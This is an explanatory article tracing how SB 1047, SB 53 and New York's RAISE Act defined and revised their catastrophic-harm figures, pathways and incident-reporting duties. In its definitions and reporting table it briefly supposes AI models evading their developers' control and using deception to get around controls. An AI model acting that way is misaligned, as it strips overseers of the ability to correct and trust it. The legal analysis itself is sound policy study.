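# How SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act chose their catastrophic-harm figures

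## Three AI bills and what a harm figure does in them

SB 1047 and SB 53, from California, and the RAISE Act, from New York, are state bills about the most powerful artificial intelligence models. They address rare and very large disasters, such as an epidemic begun with a weapon that a model helped someone build, or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. All three bills use a harm figure to separate a catastrophe from an ordinary accident. It consists of a casualty figure, which is a number of people hurt, and a dollar figure, which is a sum of money lost. In most cases, reaching either one is enough to count as a catastrophe.

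### The bills and how they ended

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill applied to developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations at a cost above $100 million, or who spent more than $10 million on further training of such a model. Opponents often claimed that it would burden startups and academics. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejects that claim because of the cost limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects chiefly to selecting models by their size and cost.

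Wiener came back with SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law. SB 53 keeps the line at 10^26 operations, and a general-purpose model above that line is a frontier model. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. (That $500 million has nothing to do with the $500 million of damage in SB 1047, though the two are easy to mix up.)

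Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which both chambers passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after securing an agreement that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The June text covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The rewrite replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

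| Bill | Stage | Casualty figure | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | March 2024 version | "mass casualties", for weapons only | at least $500 million |
| SB 1047 | Passed August 2024, then vetoed | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million |
| SB 53 | July 2025 version | more than 100 people killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
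| RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act | Amended March 2026 | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |

The casualty figures count serious injuries equally with deaths, so an attack that killed nobody and seriously injured 51 people would pass SB 53's figure. People often misquote the figures as numbers of deaths, even in official papers. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 report by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, refers to "more than 50 deaths" on its first page and gives the full definition on its second. The committee's July report, also titled *SB 53* (2025), has the same mistake with the figure 100. Fitzgerald's report for the news service Stateline, *California, New York could become first states to enact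 laws*, has "deaths of 50 or more people", which also lowers the threshold by one person.

The other common error is to give New York's figure as 100. That figure comes from the text that Hochul signed in December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces that text and marks it as enacted. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 rewrite, repealed the whole article and changed the figure to "more than fifty people". The December text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, 19 March 2026, so on paper the older figure may have been in force for eight days.

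### From a figure to a definition

A harm figure alone would cover far too many events, since a heatwave can injure more than 50 people and many software failures cost a billion dollars. Each definition therefore also requires a harm pathway, meaning one of a few listed ways a model can be involved, and a causal link between the harm and the model or its developer.

SB 53 is the best example, since it is in force and New York has copied it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will "materially contribute" to harm above the figure. That phrase is the causal link. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

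- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form also does not count. Neither does a fall in share value, so a crash in an AI company's stock cannot count toward the billion dollars.

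Suppose criminals use step-by-step instructions from a frontier model to shut down a power grid, causing $2 billion of damage. The loss is twice SB 53's dollar figure, but the case probably falls outside its definition because people ran the attack, and the cyberattack pathway covers only a model acting without meaningful oversight. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would probably have covered it, because its pathway included a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. At $600 million, SB 1047 would still have applied, while the damage would also fall short of SB 53's dollar figure.

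So the figures in the table don't rank the bills by strictness, since a bill can have a low figure and narrow pathways. Between its July 2025 version and the signed one, SB 53 lowered its figure from 100 people to 50 but stopped counting a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

The bills also differ in the causal link they require between a model and a harm. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 centered on "hazardous capability", a model's ability to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final version instead used "critical harm" that a model "caused or materially enabled". The June 2025 RAISE Act used the same term and verbs. For harm done by another person, it also required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor and that the person's conduct be both foreseeable and reasonably preventable. The laws now in place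 in both states use "materially contribute", which looks like the easiest of these tests to satisfy.

SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. This gave the figure a second use, as a benchmark for judging the severity of harms the bill did not list.

### What the figure set off

Before any harm occurs, a developer has to judge whether a model could cause harm on the stated scale. The bills differ a great deal in what follows from that judgment.

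Under SB 1047, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a means of shutting a model down before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and they could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The heaviest fines, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training and 30 percent for repeat violations, would have depended on a different test, which had no harm figure. The violation had to cause death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or pose an imminent threat to public safety.

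SB 53 does not bar developers from releasing a model. A large frontier developer must publish a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill sets no standard for these disclosures and only requires companies to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and some incidents count even if they fall far below the harm figure. For example, loss of control of a model counts if it injures one person.

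New York went from the first approach to the second. Under the text that Hochul signed in December 2025, a developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that bar with disclosure duties close to California's. A large developer now needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may deploy a frontier model in the state, but this requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model is. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their former size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

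The stakes in choosing a number therefore changed. Halving the figure could be expensive for a company when that figure helps determine whether it may sell its product, but the company loses much less when the figure determines what goes into a published report.

### How to read the record

A California bill goes through committees and a full vote in one chamber, then in the other. Each time legislators amend it, the state prints the full text again as a new, dated bill version. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which logs every step, lists seven amendments to SB 53 between 27 February and 5 September 2025. Comparing consecutive versions can date a change in the harm figure to within weeks, and to within days near the end of the session.

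Before a committee votes on a bill, its staff write a committee analysis to explain the bill to members. A floor analysis does the same for the whole chamber. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April 2024, is 38 pages long. It summarises the bill clause by clause, comments on it, and lists the groups for and against it. These analyses are the obvious place to look for an explanation of a bill's harm figure.

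Bills that would cost the state money also go to each chamber's appropriations committee, which can put them on its "suspense file", a holding list. The committee later goes through the list in one sitting and passes, amends or kills each bill. It usually does this without public debate, which makes it hard to learn why a text changed. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's list on 6 May 2024, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records. SB 53 went onto the Senate's in April 2025 and the Assembly's in August, and both times the committee released it with amendments.

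If the second chamber changes a bill, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs the bill or returns it with a veto message, a published letter explaining the veto.

New York legislators usually introduce the same text in both chambers and mark successive versions with letters. The Senate printed the RAISE Act's A version on 3 June 2025 and its B version on 9 June, and both chambers passed the B version on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The legislature did not deliver it to Governor Hochul until 9 December.

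The long gap leaves room for a chapter amendment, a bargain with no counterpart in the California bills, in which the governor agrees to sign a bill only if lawmakers promise to amend it straight away. The New York Law Journal (2025) says Hochul has used the practice actively. City & State New York (2025) reported that she first proposed a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act, the talks stalled, and legislative leaders then won back some of what her proposal had cut. In her signing memorandum, Hochul complained of duties imposed "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An act signed on these terms is partly a placeholder for the negotiated wording, which is in the next year's bill.

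These documents are not equally good evidence. A bill's text shows what changed and between which dates, but not why. Committee analyses give the official reason where staff recorded one, though the "50 deaths" slip shows that their wording is not always exact. Statements by sponsors, opponents and governors show declared motives, which may not be the only ones. For example, the sponsor's announcement in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasizes protections that go beyond California's, as one might expect from a legislator whose bill was about to be rewritten along California's lines.

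Similar wording is even weaker evidence of how a bill's harm figure was chosen. The June 2025 RAISE Act and the final SB 1047 describe criminal conduct by a model in almost identical words, including "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", so New York's drafters very likely consulted the California bill. But they set their harm figures at 100 people and $1 billion, where SB 1047 had mass casualties and $500 million. The evidence is stronger for New York's later move to 50 people, because the wording matches and there are also reports from the time that the governor and legislature meant to align the law with California's.

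## The texts of SB 1047: mass casualties and $500 million

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the text Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August, and the enrolled text of 3 September, the clean copy that goes to the governor. The dollar threshold stayed at $500 million throughout, and the casualty threshold stayed at "mass casualties", without a number. But legislators rewrote most of the wording around them, changing which disasters each threshold applied to and how much a model had to contribute.

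### How the definition changed

The analysis that staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote for the hearing of 2 April records the starting point. A hazardous capability was a model's ability to enable any of these harms:

- mass casualties from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage;
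- equally costly damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The staff were describing the 20 March version, but the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as introduced on 7 February, already lists the same harms. The 16 April version repeats them word for word. The 5 June version prints deleted words alongside new ones, and the deleted words match February's, so the list was still in place on 16 May. The Senate therefore amended the bill five times and passed it without changing the harm definition.

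All the changes came in the Assembly. The table gives the wording at each stage, except for the weapons pathway, which did not change. "Covered model" is the bill's term for a model it regulated.

| Version | Term and causal link | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Conduct by the model itself | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 May | "Hazardous capability": harm "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | At least $500 million | At least $500 million, from conduct that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human" | "Other threats" of comparable severity |
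| 5 June | Same term, but the comparison is with a world that still has the models exempt from most of the bill's duties | At least $500 million | At least $500 million; adds the "necessary mental state", and bodily harm or theft of or harm to property | "Other grave threats" of comparable severity |
| Committee text of 18 June | "Critical harm", "caused or enabled by" a covered model | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Mass casualties or at least $500 million, from conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony" | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |
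| Passed in August | "Critical harm", "caused or materially enabled by" a covered model | Mass casualties or at least $500 million, from a model attacking or giving "precise instructions" | Mass casualties or at least $500 million, with limited human oversight, from a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |

The 5 June edits mostly fixed problems in the earlier wording. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended or knew, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything in the legal sense. Under the new wording, the test was therefore whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it with the required state of mind.

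The larger change came two weeks later, when staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached a full rewrite of the bill to their analysis for the 18 June hearing. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, and LegiScan lists a new version dated 20 June, so the rewrite almost certainly entered the bill then.

As part of the change, the staff replaced the term "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" because they found having both confusing. The bill had used "critical harm" since February, but only as a label for any harm on the hazardous-capability list. After the change, developers had to consider the harms a model could cause or enable rather than the capabilities it had.

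The same rewrite added the words "mass casualties" to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct pathways, which had previously covered only monetary damage. Before the change, an attack on a water system that killed a thousand people and did $100 million of damage would not have qualified under the cyberattack pathway, and a prosecutor would have had to rely on the catch-all. After it, the deaths alone would have been enough to qualify. This was the most important change to SB 1047's casualty figure, but the staff, who explained most of their amendments one by one, gave no reason for it.

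The June rewrite also narrowed the bill. California's Penal Code defines "serious" and "violent" felonies by fixed lists, mostly of crimes such as murder, robbery and arson. Ordinary embezzlement and computer fraud are on neither list, so the autonomous-conduct provision would probably no longer have covered a model that stole $500 million by those means. The final text restored that coverage by including any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence and results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.

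That last rewording most likely dates from mid-August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes changes Wiener made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and says the updated bill text would be available within days. The next version LegiScan lists is dated 19 August. The other possible dates are 3 July and 22 August.

### How much a model had to contribute

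How strict a harm figure is depends on the causal link a bill requires between the AI model and the harm. In SB 1047, this requirement changed more often than any other part of the definition.

Under the February wording, a model had a hazardous capability if an attacker without access to any covered model would have found the harm "significantly more difficult to cause". On 5 June the comparison changed, so that the attacker could still use covered models that qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim this exemption by certifying that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and it removed most of the bill's duties. After the change, a new model no longer counted as hazardous if it added little to what exempt models could already do.

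The Assembly staff thought this kind of test would exclude too many harms. They wrote that an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. According to Wiener and the bill's sponsors, the test was meant only to exclude cases where a model repeated information that people could find elsewhere. So the committee replaced it with "caused or enabled" and a separate exclusion for harms arising from publicly accessible information.

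This fixed the robot problem but created another, because "enabled" doesn't specify how much a model must contribute. If a terrorist used a model to translate a manual, the model arguably enabled any attack that followed. The staff also saw gaps in the new exclusion. For instance, it didn't cover information that was online only because another advanced model had produced it. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

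The enrolled text required a closer link between the model and the harm. The model had to have "materially" enabled the harm. For cyberattacks, the model had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for one, so general advice on hacking was no longer enough. It is less clear whether malicious code counts as "precise instructions". The exclusion for public information now covered only what an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, which partly answers the staff's objection.

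The bill also gained two exclusions. Harm from a model combined with other software did not count if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the harm. Harm also did not count unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, takes that last exclusion to mean that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", that is, whether the attacker would have failed without it. That reading would bring back something close to the February comparison. It is narrower than the bill's wording, though, because a model can materially help with an attack that would have happened anyway. The summary is also not a very safe guide to the definition, because its paraphrase omits "mass casualties" from both the cyberattack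 and the autonomous-conduct pathways, two months after the committee added the phrase to them.

The June rewrite also removed a buffer beneath the harm figure. Previously, to claim the exemption, a developer had to rule out both that its model had a hazardous capability and that it "may come close to possessing" one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A developer would have taken a risk by certifying a model that could enable $400 million of damage. When the committee abolished the exemption, the effective line moved from somewhat below $500 million to $500 million itself.

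### What "mass casualties" could mean

The February, April, June and enrolled texts of SB 1047 do not define "mass casualties". Each version keeps its definitions in one list, and the enrolled list has no entry for the term between "full shutdown" and "model weight". A definition could only have been added in July or August and removed before the final vote, which is very unlikely. "Damage" is not defined either.

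When a statute leaves a term undefined, California courts start with its ordinary meaning, then consider the surrounding words and the law's purpose. If the term is still ambiguous, they turn to the legislative history, which includes committee analyses. The ordinary meaning of "mass casualties" gives a court little guidance. "Casualties" normally includes the injured as well as the dead, though many people use it to mean deaths only, and "mass" means a large number without specifying how many.

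"Mass casualty" has its most settled meaning in emergency medicine, where a mass casualty incident is one that produces more patients than local services can handle with their normal resources. The number therefore depends on the place. A bus crash with fifteen badly injured passengers may well qualify in a rural county but not in Los Angeles. But some ambulance services set a fixed number in their plans, and it can be as low as five patients.

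Other laws don't establish how many casualties count as "mass casualties" under SB 1047. A federal statute on assistance to local police defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. Federal law on defence against weapons of mass destruction describes weapons that can kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people". California's own criminal law on such weapons refers to "widespread, disabling illness or injury", which is closer to SB 1047's subject but includes no number.

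These low numbers would probably matter little in a case under SB 1047, because other evidence suggests a higher one. The only opening finding on AI's dangers gives weapons of mass destruction as an example, and the Assembly staff described the ban on release as reserved for "extreme cases". The bill also lists mass casualties beside $500 million of damage, as if they were similarly serious. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, and at that rate $500 million corresponds to about 38 deaths. A court might therefore have chosen a number in the dozens, but nothing in the text required it to.

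No regulator could have set a number for "mass casualties" either. According to the section-by-section summary, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds, issued binding rules on audits and published voluntary safety guidance. Earlier versions would have required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill, which might have explained the term to jurors. The summary's list of the agency's duties in August doesn't include jury instructions.

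Developers would have had to interpret "mass casualties" long before any judge did. They would have needed to do so when assessing models before release, and when deciding whether a safety incident had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. They would have had 72 hours to report such an incident. The vagueness matters more for an attack on a pipeline or a hospital network, where the plausible death toll ranges from none to a few hundred, than for biological weapons. A model that can help someone make a contagious pathogen is dangerous on almost any reading of the phrase.

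### The $500 million: inflation, related incidents and the other dollar figure

The $500 million figure never changed, but the 5 June version required the state to adjust it for inflation every year from 1 January 2026, using the California Consumer Price Index and rounding to the nearest $100. The enrolled text kept this clause. At 3 percent inflation, the figure would have reached about $670 million after ten adjustments and would have taken 24 adjustments to pass the $1 billion that SB 53 later adopted.

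SB 1047 had wording that covered losses from several related cyberattacks, but no such wording for a model's autonomous conduct. From February, the bill counted cyberattack damage from "a single incident or multiple related incidents". The June rewrite kept that rule in slightly different words, and the enrolled text referred instead to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Under either wording, two linked attacks costing $300 million each would probably have met the $500 million threshold. For autonomous conduct, a prosecutor could have argued that a month of thefts by one model was a single course of conduct, but a developer could have answered that the drafters knew how to allow for a series and did so only for cyberattacks.

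No version of the bill set a dollar figure for the weapons pathway. If someone had used a model's help to set off a radiological device that injured nobody but left a city centre unusable, at a cost of $5 billion, that would have been a critical harm only under the catch-all.

Unlike the $500 million harm figure, the bill's $100 million figure was a training-cost threshold that helped determine which models the bill covered. It was added only on 5 June. Before that, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or enough computing power to be expected to match the performance of a model trained at that level in 2024. Afterwards, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. A model that cost $90 million to train would have been outside the bill even if it later helped cause $2 billion of damage. The two sums had identical inflation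 clauses, which may be one reason people confuse them.

### An attack with 40 deaths and $300 million of damage

Suppose attackers follow a covered model's precise instructions, which they could not have found elsewhere, and cut off a city's power during a heatwave. Forty people die, and repairs and spoiled goods come to $300 million.

Under the wording that lasted from February to early June, this attack does not qualify under the cyberattack pathway, because the damage is $200 million below the threshold and the deaths don't count toward it. A prosecutor could try to count the deaths as "damage", which would add about $520 million at the Department of Transportation's rate, but that strains the word. There is a better case for counting lost business. A long power cut can easily cost a city's companies more than the repairs, and the bill did not specify whether such losses counted.

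Under the June rewrite and later versions of the bill, the case depends on whether 40 deaths count as "mass casualties". They almost certainly do by the standards of emergency medicine, particularly as a blackout that kills 40 people would send many more to hospital. A developer would reply that the bill was about catastrophes on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and that 40 deaths are closer to a bad industrial accident. The prosecutor has the stronger argument on the ordinary meaning of the words, but neither side could be sure of winning.

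If the court sided with the developer, the catch-all for "other grave harms" would still be available. Forty deaths and $300 million of damage look comparable in severity to $500 million of damage with no deaths. But the word "other" could exclude this case. Courts are often reluctant to apply a general clause to a case that a specific clause has just excluded, and the legislature had written a specific clause for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On that reading, the catch-all was for different kinds of disaster, such as the radiological device that injured nobody. The argument against that reading is that a clause about comparable severity would be of little use if it could never cover a harm that fell just short of the listed ones.

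If the attackers had used a nerve agent instead, the $300 million would not have counted in any version of the bill, and the case would have depended only on the 40 deaths.

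## The texts of SB 53: from one hundred people to fifty

SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, so no court would have to decide how many casualties are "mass". The signed law requires more than 50 people to be killed or seriously injured to meet its casualty threshold. A nerve-agent attack that killed 40 people would meet this threshold only if it also seriously injured at least 11 others. The bill began with no harm figure, and its casualty figure was 100 for almost five months before it became 50.

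### One hundred people, February to July 2025

The text that Wiener introduced on 7 January was a single sentence declaring that the Legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models and to help the state use AI. The first figures appeared in the version of 27 February, which defined "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model "will result in" more than 100 people being killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The definition listed four pathways to such harm: the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack; a crime by a model acting with limited human intervention; and a model evading control.

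The drafter clearly worked from SB 1047. The pathway for crimes repeats that bill's phrase "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", and the definition of an employee still refers to "critical harm from covered models", using two SB 1047 terms that the February text never defines. So the drafter almost certainly changed both harm thresholds on purpose, replacing "mass casualties" with a number and raising the dollar figure from $500 million to $1 billion.

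SB 53 also differed in applying both figures to every pathway from the start, while SB 1047 had no dollar figure for weapons. A radiological device that injured nobody but did $5 billion of damage would therefore probably have met SB 53's definition. But SB 53 never had a catch-all like SB 1047's, so a harm just below both figures was outside the definition, however serious it was.

At first, not much depended on this. The February bill would have created a public computing cluster and protected employees who reported critical risks, but it put no safety duties on developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for a hearing on 8 April, still uses the term "critical risks". The committee passed the bill 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list for uncontroversial bills. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The harm figures were the same on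 27 February and 8 July, so the amendments of 27 March and 23 May most likely did not change them.

On 8 July Wiener greatly expanded SB 53, adding duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. "Critical risk" became "catastrophic risk", most likely in the same amendments, but the new name itself had no legal effect. A change in the causal link mattered more. By then a developer's work only had to "materially contribute" to the harm. The earlier wording, "will result in", would have been hard to apply to a model that gave attackers one useful piece of help among many.

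### The change to fifty

Nine days later, the casualty figure fell to 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the 16 July hearing, gives the figure as 100 in its summary, which describes the 8 July version. But the analysis also prints the amendments that Wiener had agreed to make, which set the figure at 50. The opening pages list seven groups of amendments, none of which includes the casualty figure. It appears near the end, among amendments that the staff introduce as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup".

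The committee passed the bill "as amended" that day, and LegiScan lists an Assembly amendment on 17 July. The new figure almost certainly entered the bill with that amendment.

The only real alternative is 2 September, when the Assembly adopted the Appropriations Committee's amendments. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), a list of its decisions on 29 August, describes two changes to SB 53. The committee removed the requirement for outside audits and raised the revenue threshold for developers from $100 million to $500 million. The entries for several other bills include "among other changes" or similar words, but the SB 53 entry does not, so an unmentioned change to the casualty figure is unlikely.

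The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September version, also gives the figure as 50. It isn't very careful. Its summary lists a duty on operators of computing clusters that comes from SB 1047, and it calls the penalties "unspecified", although the July amendments had specified them. Much of its text is copied word for word from the July committee analysis, but someone changed 100 to 50 in the sentence on catastrophic risk, so the staff knew about the new figure.

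| Version | Term | Casualty figure | Dollar figure | Cyberattacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | None | None | None | None |
| 27 February | "Critical risk" | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Any |
| 8 July | "Catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | Same | Those that a model can "conduct or assist in" |
| 17 July | Same | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same |
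| 5 September, signed 29 September | Same | More than 50 | Same, but a fall in share value does not count | Those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |

The full Assembly and Senate first voted on the figure of 50 in September. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on the 12th, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day.

### Who counts toward the fifty

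The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed at least 13 people, shows what the change could mean. About 5,500 people went to hospital, where doctors classed 17 as critical and 37 as severe. Some of the critical patients died, so the number killed or severely injured was probably between 54 and 70. If a frontier model had given the attackers expert-level help, the attack would have passed the figure of 50 but not 100.

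That count depends on what a "serious injury" is, and SB 53 does not define the term. Doctors classed nearly a thousand other victims in Tokyo as moderately ill, mostly with eye problems. If those injuries counted as serious, the attack would have exceeded both figures. A court might borrow the Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury", which includes concussion, broken bones and loss of consciousness. Under that definition, an explosion or a panicked crowd could bring the count to 51 with few or no deaths.

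The change also altered how the casualty figure compares with the $1 billion figure. The Department of Transportation values each death prevented at roughly $13 million, so $1 billion corresponds to about 77 deaths. The casualty figure was above 77 until July and has been below it since. The comparison is rough because the casualty figure also includes injuries, which the department values less than deaths.

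### What counts toward the $1 billion

The dollar figure stayed at $1 billion from the February text to the signed law, but the July amendments changed what counts toward it. They replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property." Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that a theft damages no rights, because the owner of an emptied bank account still has a legal right to the money. The new wording removes that argument by including loss.

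The same amendments defined property as "tangible or intangible property". Intangible property includes bank balances and trade secrets, so dropping the word "money" probably left nothing out.

The new wording created a problem with share prices. Shares are intangible property, and a serious cyberattack on a large listed company can take more than a billion dollars off its market value in a day, even if the repairs cost far less. By 5 September the bill had a separate section excluding "loss of value of equity". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for an 11 September hearing, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion covers shares in any company, including the victim of an attack. It doesn't mention bonds or cryptocurrency, though a developer could argue that a lower price is not a "loss of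 property".

Whether lost income counts as property damage is a harder question. If a model shut down a port's computers for two weeks, the ships and cargo might be unharmed while businesses lost $3 billion in sales. California courts often treat such losses separately from property damage. In 2019, for example, the state's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not sue for negligence over lost income alone. That case was about liability, not the meaning of "property", but a developer would certainly cite it. It is also unclear whether the cost of medical care and emergency services counts. If none of these losses count, the $1 billion figure is much harder to reach than it looks, especially for attacks on infrastructure.

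### One incident or many

The February version did not require the harm to come from one event. On 8 July the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By 5 September it covered only harm from "a single incident", so one of the last three sets of amendments removed "scheme, or course of conduct".

This could matter more than the change from 100 people to 50. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $10 million from each of 150 companies over six months. The thefts total $1.5 billion and are plainly a course of conduct, but it is much less clear that they are a single incident, and the law doesn't define "incident". The same question would arise about the casualty figure if someone used a model's help to make a poison and sent it to ten cities, seriously injuring six people in each.

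A court would probably look for one act with many effects. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread by itself from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. That looks like one incident, since the attackers released the malware once. A criminal group that broke into the same companies one at a time could do equal damage without any single incident passing the figure. SB 1047 would have handled such cyberattacks better because it counted a "series of cyberattacks" together.

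### Which conduct by a model counts

The 8 July version required the harm to involve a "dangerous capability", meaning a model's capacity to do one of the listed things, while the signed law requires it to involve a model actually "doing" one of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this as folding one definition into the other, but the list also became narrower. The 8 July version covered a model's crimes if they involved only "limited human intervention", while the signed law covers them only if there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

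The list of crimes also shrank. In February it included any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The 8 July version listed extortion, theft, and any serious or violent felony. The final version lists murder, assault, extortion and theft. The July version would have covered a model that burned down $2 billion of warehouses without hurting anyone, since arson is a serious felony. The final version would cover the fire only if the model had also evaded control or if its conduct was a cyberattack.

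The final version also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so deaths from a military operation that lawfully used a frontier model would not count, however many there were. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Suppose again that people follow a model's precise instructions to cut off a city's power, causing 40 deaths and $300 million of damage, but that the attack also seriously injures 30 people. The total of 70 deaths and injuries is too low for the versions of February and 8 July. It is high enough for the 17 July version, which still covered a model that could assist in a cyberattack. It is also high enough for the signed law, but the attack no longer qualifies because people carried it out. The attack would therefore have counted only in the versions of 17 July and, most likely,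 2 September.

### Incidents that developers must report

Some of the law's duties apply to much smaller harms. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The table compares the 8 July list of incidents with the list in the signed law. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds.

| Event | 8 July version | Signed law |
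|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Reportable even if no harm follows | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or any damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
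| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

One injured person is therefore enough in two of the four cases, and the injury does not have to be serious. The July committee amendments had added a fifth kind of incident, in which a model reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time, but it is not in the signed law.

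These changes made the harm figure more important for incident reports than it had been in July. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and it destroys $900 million of a company's data, injuring nobody. Under the 8 July text, the developer would have had to report this, even if the damage had been only $900. Under the signed law, it does not have to, unless the model also used deception in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. If the loss were $1.1 billion, it would exceed the dollar figure, and the developer would have to report it as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

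The law is unclear about disasters that turn out smaller than expected. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the attack kills 12, one could argue that the risk materialized, because a catastrophic risk existed and harm followed. One could equally argue that it did not, because the harm never passed 50 people. A cautious developer would report the attack.

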